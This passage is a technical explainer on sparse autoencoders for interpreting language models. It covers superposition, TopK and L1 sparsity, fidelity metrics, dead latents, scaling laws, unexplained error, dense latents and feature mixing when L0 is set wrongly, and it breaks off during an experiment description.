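# Sparsity and representational capacity in sparse autoencoders, and whether sparsity schedules and dynamic activation help

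## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how are its sparsity and fidelity measured?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes in an activation vector, the list of numbers that the larger network holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one image. It outputs an approximate copy of that vector, built as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can recognise, so that the sum describes what the network is representing. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable components. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language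 Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied it to small language models. By 2024, Anthropic was using it on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI on GPT-4 (Shu, Wu et al., 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

The more directions an autoencoder can use at once, the more accurately it can reconstruct the vector, but the harder the resulting sum is to interpret. A good deal of the design work since 2023 has gone into improving this tradeoff by changing how directions activate, letting their number vary between inputs, or tightening the limit on that number during training.

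### Why single neurons are hard to read

An individual neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector, often doesn't correspond to a single concept. In a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the network itself represents as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each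 is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom appear together.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. This rule fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, it recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, whereas a purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Recovering the features accurately therefore requires a nonlinear step, such as the one in a sparse autoencoder.

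It is less certain how far real networks use superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in simple networks, where features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but left open what carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, because they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the features are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is lower when the neuron fires for two of the features (0.69) than for one (0.82), so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

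Neurons may also be a better basis than the early work suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in MLP layers (the feed-forward blocks of a language model) form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. That result does not obviously extend to the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output and from which many sparse autoencoders take their input. Cunningham and colleagues see little reason to expect features to line up with the residual stream's coordinates.

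### Encoder, decoder and loss

Suppose each activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few feature directions out of a great many. Finding the weights means recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which is possible only because most of the weights are zero. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read.

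Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard design as follows, for an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$, takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a learned bias, and replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU function). The resulting $n$ numbers are called latents. Each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, sums the results, and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. The number of latents, $n$, is called the width and is normally much larger than $d$. For example, Bricken and colleagues tried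 widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. On its own this loss gives no reason to use few latents, and there are two basic ways to supply one. The older adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values times a coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

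A latent now stays above zero only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The decoder directions need a fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking all the latents and lengthening the directions to match. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction, but the researcher learns how many latents a given $\lambda$ leaves active only after training. The penalty also lowers the values of the latents that remain active, a bias known as shrinkage.

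The alternative is the TopK rule, which Gao and colleagues took over from earlier work on autoencoders:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

A TopK activation keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is then just the reconstruction loss, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. However, every token gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term, which Gao and colleagues say is probably suboptimal.

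### A small example

Take activation vectors with two entries and an autoencoder with three latents. Let the decoder directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Let the encoder use the same three directions, with all biases at zero, and suppose that the network's true features lie along them too.

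If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is $x = (2, 0)$. The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving $z = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2d_1 = (2, 0)$, which equals $x$. Here three features fit into two dimensions without error because all the interference is negative.

Adding feature 2 with strength 1 changes the activation vector to $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\ 0.87)$, and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. So $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$ and the copy is $(1.5, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.75. The latent for feature 2 is 0 instead of 1, and the latent for feature 1 is 1.5 instead of 2. The latents $(2, 1, 0)$ would have reproduced the vector exactly, but this encoder does not produce them. A TopK rule with $k = 1$ gives the same latents as this encoder on both inputs, and raising $k$ to 2 changes nothing because the second-largest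 dot product is zero. If all three features are present at equal strength, the directions sum to the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features.

### Three meanings of capacity

Writers use "capacity" loosely, and Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that go by that name in work on superposition. For a sparse autoencoder, three quantities are worth distinguishing. Width is the number of directions available across all inputs. The number of active latents is how many of those directions the autoencoder uses to describe a single input. Detail is how many different activation vectors the code can tell apart, and it depends on the width, the number of active latents, and how precisely their values matter.

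By a rough count, doubling the number of active latents adds far more room for detail than doubling the dictionary width. With a width of 32,768 and 32 active latents, there are about $2^{362}$ possible selections, so it takes about 362 bits to state which latents fired. Doubling the width adds 32 bits, one for each active latent, while doubling the number of active latents brings the total to about 664. The value of each active latent carries further information. These figures are upper limits, since a trained autoencoder uses only a small part of the possible selections, but they explain why a wider dictionary is a weak substitute for more active latents.

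A sparse autoencoder can be maximally sparse and reconstruct its inputs perfectly without revealing any structure in them. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each its own latent.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents above zero per input. A lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder. In a TopK autoencoder L0 is $k$, but with an L1 penalty it has to be counted after training. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range.

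Fidelity has two common measures. Explained variance compares the copy with the original vector:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector and the sums run over many inputs. A perfect copy scores 1, and an autoencoder that always returns the average scores 0. Some papers report the fraction itself as normalised mean squared error, where lower is better. In the example above, suppose there are six equally common inputs, made up of each feature alone at strength 2 and the three combinations $2d_1 + d_2$, $2d_2 + d_3$ and $2d_3 + d_1$. Exactly one latent fires on each input, so L0 is 1. The errors sum to 2.25 against a total variation of 21, so the explained variance is about 0.89.

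Neither L0 nor fidelity means much without the other. Principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along perpendicular axes, reconstructs activation vectors perfectly if it keeps every axis, but its L0 is then about as large as the number of dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues include it as a baseline for that reason. Researchers therefore usually train several autoencoders at different sparsity levels and plot fidelity against L0. One design beats another on this measure if it has higher fidelity at the same L0 and width.

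Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, although a small error in the wrong direction may change what the network does next. Loss recovered tests this by putting the copy back into the network in place of the original vector and letting the computation run on:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each $H$ is a cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the language model predicts the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^*$ is the loss when the copy replaces the vector, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these losses were 3.0, 3.4 and 12.0, the score would be 8.6/9.0, or about 0.96.

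Loss recovered overstates fidelity because zeroing out the residual stream damages a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula. Yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which is a better measure of how much is missing. Loss recovered can still rank autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, because they share the baseline $H_0$, but differences in the second decimal place can be large in practice.

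The two kinds of fidelity mostly agree. Gao and colleagues varied the autoencoder's width at a fixed L0 and found a clean power-law relation between squared error and the damage to the model's predictions. The relation can fail to hold when the number of active latents at test time differs from the number in training.

### Dead latents

A sparse autoencoder can use fewer latents than its width suggests, because some may be dead, meaning that they never or almost never become active. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Dead latents tend to stay dead because a latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss yields no gradient (no signal about how to change the weights) that could reactivate it. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and they cite an earlier Anthropic autoencoder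 in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents. At intervals during training, they looked for latents that had stopped firing and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialize each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that gives dead latents a gradient.

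AuxK starts from what the live latents have missed, the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Among the dead latents it picks the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest encoder values, typically 512, and uses only those to build an approximation $\hat{e}$ of the error. The training loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Training thus moves dead latents towards the part of the activation vector that the live ones leave out, until some of them rank among the $k$ largest and begin to fire normally. The extra computation is about 10%. With both measures in place, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

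### Measuring whether the latents mean anything

A code can be sparse and faithful even if its directions match no feature of the network. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and SAEBench collects the common ones.

The automated interpretability score measures how well a written explanation of a latent predicts where it fires. One language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a short description. A judge model then uses the description to predict the latent's behaviour on new passages. Cunningham and colleagues scored the correlation between predicted and actual values, while SAEBench scores how accurately the judge picks out the passages that activate the latent. Overly broad explanations can do well on some versions of the test. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at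 the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation covering every "stop" received a high score.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. It selects the latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy with a single latent suggests that the autoencoder has a latent dedicated to the concept. The number of latents in the probe is also written $k$, but it is unrelated to the $k$ in TopK.

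SAEBench uses the first letters of tokens to measure feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over the role of a general one on some tokens. For example, an autoencoder might have one latent for "starts with S" and another for the token "short". It can use one fewer active latent on that token by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general one inactive. The absorption score is based on the direction that a supervised classifier uses to detect the letter. It is the share of the autoencoder's representation along that direction that comes from latents other than the main ones for the letter. Dead latents can distort this score. In the first release of the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found relatively little absorption in ReLU autoencoders, but after better training the same design showed the most. They now attribute the earlier finding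 to a high share of dead latents.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The test zeroes a few latents that encode gender and measures how much the classifier's accuracy improves on balanced data. The score is this gain divided by the largest possible gain, which is the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and one trained directly on profession. If gender and profession share latents, removing gender also removes information about profession, and the score stays low.

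Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and needs no biased data. It trains one classifier for each class, such as accountant, architect or dentist, then sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the others, so it is high when each class has its own latents. SCR and TPP appear in many comparisons of autoencoder designs, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against relying on either.

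## Why does reconstruction get worse when fewer latents may fire?

Each active latent accounts for one part of the activation vector, and whatever they leave out is reconstruction error. When the features are perpendicular, the size of that error follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

### Keeping the k largest coefficients

Suppose an activation vector is a sum of perpendicular feature directions of length 1, $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$, and an autoencoder has learned all of these directions exactly. It may use only a set $S$ of $k$ of them, with latent values $z_i$. The squared error then splits into one term per feature:

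$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 = \sum_{i \in S} (a_i - z_i)^2 + \sum_{i \notin S} a_i^2$$

The first sum is zero when every $z_i$ equals $a_i$. The second is smallest when $S$ contains the $k$ largest coefficients. So the least possible error is the sum of the squared remaining coefficients, and training cannot lower it.

If four latents have coefficients of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the squares add up to 30. The latent with the largest coefficient captures 16/30 of the squared length, or 53%. The largest two capture 83%, the largest three 97% and all four 100%. Each added latent captures less than the one before because the largest coefficients are used first, so removing a latent loses more of the squared length when few are left.

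Real features overlap, which changes the sum. In the earlier example with directions 120 degrees apart, reconstructing $2d_1 + d_2$ with one active latent left an error of 0.75. Perpendicular features of the same strengths would leave an error of 1. The overlap lowers the error because the first latent can partly account for the second feature by taking the value 1.5 instead of 2, but that value is wrong for the first feature. The same pressure to reduce error also acts on the decoder directions, where it can lead to feature mixing.

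The earlier count of possible selections can also be used to estimate how much extra width would make up for fewer active latents. Choosing which 20 of 16,384 latents fire carries $\log_2 \binom{16384}{20}$, or about 219 bits, and choosing 40 carries about 401. To reach 401 bits with only 20 active latents, an autoencoder would need about 9 million latents, some 550 times as many. In measurements, much less extra width is needed than this estimate suggests, as the scaling laws below show.

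### Measured curves

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, trained ordinary TopK autoencoders as baselines for a method that predicts a separate $k$ for each input. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures for explained variance.

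| k | Explained variance | Unexplained share | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.172 | |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 17% |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 17% |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 19% |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.073 | 24% |

The first 20 latents explain 83% of the variance, and the next 300 add only ten percentage points. Halving the 17% left unexplained at $k = 20$ takes more than eight times as many active latents.

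The same team's curve for CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, climbs further. With 4,096 latents, explained variance rises from 0.863 at $k = 60$ to 0.980 at $k = 260$. But CLIP vectors have only 512 entries, so 260 active latents is more than half the number of dimensions, which makes near-perfect reconstruction much less impressive.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues varied the strength of the L1 penalty and also found a smooth curve with no knee, meaning no point at which further latents suddenly stopped helping. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activation vectors into a sparse basis, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

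A smooth curve is weak evidence against a single correct basis. The vector with coefficients 4, 3, 2 and 1 has exactly one correct decomposition into its features, yet its curve has no knee before it reaches 100%. A sharp knee would appear if most inputs contained the same number of features at similar strengths, but there is little reason to expect that of text, so the curve would be smooth with or without a single correct basis. The smoothness does mean that researchers can't find the right number of active latents by looking for a knee.

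### How far width compensates

A wider autoencoder can reconstruct an input with fewer active latents because it can have latents for rarer features. It can also use one latent for a common combination that a narrower autoencoder would describe with two.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 on GPT-4. For TopK autoencoders with $n$ latents, trained until the loss stopped improving, they fitted the unexplained share of variance as

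$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term falls as the autoencoder widens. Because the coefficient of $\ln k \ln n$ is negative, it falls faster when more latents are active: in proportion to $n^{-0.16}$ at $k = 32$ and $n^{-0.22}$ at $k = 128$. The second term doesn't depend on width at all, so it sets a floor, and the floor drops slowly as $k$ rises. Putting numbers into the formula gives these unexplained shares:

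| Width | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Floor (unlimited width) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

By this fit, doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 at a width of 32,768 improves reconstruction about as much as tripling the width, and raising $k$ to 128 improves it about as much as a ninefold increase in width. Counting possible codes gave a much larger estimate of the width needed because it treats every selection of latents as equally useful, whereas training places new latents where activation vectors fall.

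These shares are much larger than those for Gemma, but the two sets aren't comparable. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation vector to the same length before training and found that larger language models need wider autoencoders to reach the same error at the same $k$.

Wider autoencoders also take more compute to train. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ with width $n$. If compute per token grows in proportion to width, each doubling of width about triples the compute needed to train to convergence. A separate fit gave the lowest error for a given amount of training compute as $L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$, where $C$ is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under this fit, ten times the compute reduces the part of the error above 0.09 by about 18%.

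The fitted floor is 0.09 in the compute law and between 0.16 and 0.20 in the joint law for the values of $k$ tested. Neither number is very reliable as a limit. An arbitrarily wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything, so Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but they included one because it made the fits substantially better.

Raising $k$ also has a limit. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose activation vectors have 768 entries, the trends in reconstruction error began to change at around $k = 256$ and clearly no longer held at 512. At 512, many latents fired on a large share of tokens, much as principal components do, and widening the autoencoder made little difference to the error.

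Missing variance does not measure how much worse the language model predicts when it runs on the reconstruction. For GPT-4, as described earlier, the decline was equivalent to losing nine-tenths of its pretraining compute. Cunningham and colleagues had already found a large decline in Pythia-70M, a small research model, where replacing the layer 2 residual stream with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47.

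Those autoencoders are two to three years old, and training methods have since changed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer suite trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it compares widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 at target L0 values of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 had only a limited effect on explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the language model's predictions. The limited effect on explained variance is consistent with the Gemma curve, where the same doubling adds 0.022. The reduced damage to predictions suggests that the additional active latents capture components that account for little variance but that the model uses.

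In this suite, extra width didn't reliably help at every point in the network. On the outputs of attention layers (the parts of the model that move information between tokens), the wider autoencoders recovered the model's performance less consistently across layers than the narrower ones at the same L0. At layer 2, their explained variance was unusually low. He et al. suggest that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces, but they don't test this. Two widths are also too few to check a scaling law, and the wider one is about 250 times narrower than the largest GPT-4 autoencoder.

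### What remains unexplained

A floor that width doesn't remove raises the question of what is in the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this on publicly released autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each autoencoder they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation vector:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

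They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. If an autoencoder's only problem is that it lacks latents for some features, and the directions of those features overlap little with those of other features, a matrix can recover the missing features from $x$, so the error should be mostly linear.

A linear map from $x$ predicted about half of the error vector. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, with lower figures for wider autoencoders and for higher L0. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of $x$ explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Large and small autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens.

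In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the autoencoder at a fixed L0 shrank the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width. Raising L0 lowered the nonlinear error.

To explain this, Engels and colleagues model an activation vector as a sparse sum of features $y_i$ with weights $w_i$, plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. If the autoencoder has learned the $m$ most common features, with approximate directions $\hat{y}_i$ and values $\hat{w}_i$, its error is

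$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i + \sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right) + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

The first sum covers features that have no latent, and it shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider. The second covers mistakes on features that have one. The last term could be noise, or structure that isn't a sum of directions. Engels and colleagues think the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of mistakes on learned features.

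One test of this attribution used an autoencoder's own reconstructions as artificial activation vectors, so that the true features were known, with noise added both to these vectors and to the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the vectors, and the estimate of the mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. However, a similar test on sums of random directions didn't give the predicted result, so the attribution is plausible but not established.

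The loss from the sparsity limit belongs in the second sum, because a feature that has a latent but isn't among the $k$ largest gets the value zero. With coefficients 4, 3, 2 and 1 and $k = 2$, the feature with coefficient 2 is dropped, but it would be kept on an input where it was the strongest. A fixed matrix can't fully capture this dependence on which other features are present, so much of the loss should count as nonlinear error. That would explain why the nonlinear error hardly changes with width in the middle layers but falls when more latents may fire.

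The encoder may also add error by picking the wrong latents when better ones are available. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects latents step by step for each input. With the same number of active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error barely changed. Gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best selection, so the error due to the encoder could be larger than this. Still, the result suggests that a better encoder alone would not reduce the error much.

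A sparse code represents the dense component of the activations poorly, though sparsity doesn't create that component. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise and found that the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. Doubling the number of latents thus removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. Even a modest amount of noise-like content would therefore add error that looks nearly constant over any practical range of widths.

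The nonlinear error also affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, both parts restored the predictions roughly in proportion to their size. The nonlinear part was also somewhat harder to decompose. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These modest differences fit a mixture of omitted features and other structure better than they fit pure noise.

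### Latents that fire all the time

Some latents in a sparse autoencoder fire on many tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. A latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens adds $p$ to the average L0, so a few dense latents can add as much as thousands of rare ones.

Gao and colleagues found the same few frequently active latents in GPT-2 small however they trained the autoencoder. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more strongly later in the text, while another is active on about 35% and fires more strongly earlier. A third, active on 30%, responds to the first token, and a fourth, active on 20%, responds to repetitive sequences. Together these four account for about 1.25 of the active latents on an average token.

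The share can be much larger. In an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. On average, at least ten of those must be active per token. The final layers have more dense latents than the middle ones, so this example is at the high end.

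An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives good evidence that dense latents reflect signals in the language model itself that are active on a large share of tokens, rather than a fault of training. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span from the layer 25 activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in the remaining dimensions.

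Some of these signals have an obvious use. For example, a model needs its position in the sentence to predict a full stop, and that information matters at every token. Other dense latents track which words carry content, or affect how confident the model's predictions are. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some are noisy blends of sparse features.

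Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't take negative values, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. If the pairs do this, each pair takes up two places in the dictionary, but normally only one of its latents fires at a time. Gao and colleagues suggested instead that the second latent cancels spurious activity in the first, in which case both fire together and the pair uses up two of the latents that may fire. Sun and colleagues found pairs in the middle layers where the active latent switches as the topic of the text changes, which supports the first explanation for those pairs.

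Raising $k$ or adding width doesn't address the underlying problem with signals like these, which is that they aren't sparse. Engels and colleagues suggest giving the autoencoder a small dense channel alongside its sparse latents, and Sun and colleagues also propose setting aside capacity for dense subspaces. That would leave more of the $k$ active latents for rare features, but researchers would need another way to interpret the dense channel.

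## What happens to the features when the sparsity level is wrong?

The calculation with perpendicular features treated the decoder directions as fixed and counted only the detail lost when some of them go unused, but training also moves the directions. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that a low L0 does serious harm in this way. If an autoencoder may use fewer latents than its inputs have features, reducing the error turns its directions into blends of several features, which is called feature mixing. If it uses too many latents, the directions are also wrong, but for a different reason. On this view, L0 has a correct value, the true L0, equal to the average number of features present per input. Most researchers instead treat L0 as a free choice between brevity and detail.

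### Two features, one active latent

Their smallest example has two perpendicular features of length 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$. On 40% of inputs only $f_1$ is present, on 40% both are, and on 20% neither is, so the true L0 is 1.2. A feature that is present has strength 1. The autoencoder has two latents and no biases, and its encoder and decoder use the same directions. Only the latent whose direction has the larger dot product with the input may fire.

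If the latents match the features, an input with only $f_1$ costs nothing. An input with both loses one of them, for a squared error of 1, so the expected loss is 0.4. Now keep the second latent at $f_2$ and tilt the first towards it:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

The expected loss becomes

$$\frac{0.4\,(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.4\,(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

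At $\alpha = 0.6$, the loss is 0.308 on an input with $f_1$ alone and 0.077 on an input with both features, which gives an expected loss of 0.154. The mixture is slightly wrong on both kinds of input, but squared error penalises one large mistake more than two small ones. The best value of $\alpha$, about 0.618, lowers the expected loss only to 0.153.

A different dictionary does better still, with an expected loss of zero. Its first latent stays at $f_1$, and its second points along the sum of the two features, $l_2 = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When only $f_1$ is present, the dot products are 1 and 0.71, so the first latent fires and reconstructs the input exactly. When both features are present, the dot products are 1 and 1.41, so the second latent fires and does the same.

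The proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixes the second latent at $f_2$, which rules out this dictionary. Their conclusion still holds, since the correct features don't give the lowest error, but the learned features are wrong in a different way, closer to feature absorption than to a blend of two concepts. One latent matches $f_1$ but stays off whenever $f_2$ is also present, and the other represents the combination.

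The loss is exactly zero only because $f_2$ never appears alone. If $f_2$ appears alone with probability $P_2$, the pair latent captures half of its squared length in those cases, and the expected loss is $P_2/2$. With separate latents, the expected loss is $P_{12}$, the probability that both features are present. The pair dictionary therefore has the lower loss whenever $P_2 < 2P_{12}$. For features that rarely occur together, separate latents have a lower loss than the pair, and a slight tilt gives a lower loss than either.

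### Why training moves away from the correct features

Theorem F.2 of the paper extends the argument to any number of perpendicular features, with one latent for each. It again assumes no biases and shared encoder and decoder directions, and it uses the TopK rule. If, with the correct dictionary, there is a nonzero probability that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but feature $j$'s latent is not among the top $k$, then the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error, and gradient descent that starts there will move away from it.

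The proof tilts latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features on a given input. Where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ goes unreported, the error in the plane of the two features is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

This falls at a rate of $2 m_i m_j$ as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero. When both latents fire, or feature $j$ is absent, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for a small enough tilt. When latent $i$ is off, the tilt changes nothing. If strengths vary continuously, exact ties have probability zero, so a small tilt doesn't change which latents fire, and the expected loss falls.

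For example, let $m_i = 1$, $m_j = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The tilt lowers the error from 0.64 to 0.485 on an input with the unreported feature $j$, and raises it by only about 0.01 on an input without $j$. The tilt therefore lowers the average error even if inputs without $j$ are fifteen times as common as inputs with it.

The theorem's condition applies to single inputs, not to averages, which complicates the idea of a correct L0. If inputs have 11 active features on average, many have more than 11, so the theorem also applies to a TopK autoencoder with $k = 11$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly used BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch but lets the number vary between inputs. They expect their results to hold for TopK too, because the two designs are so similar. But their theorem suggests that the two differ, because with a fixed $k$ some pressure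 to mix features remains even at the true L0.

### Experiments with known features

To see what training does in practice, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activation vectors from features they chose. The smaller experiment has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

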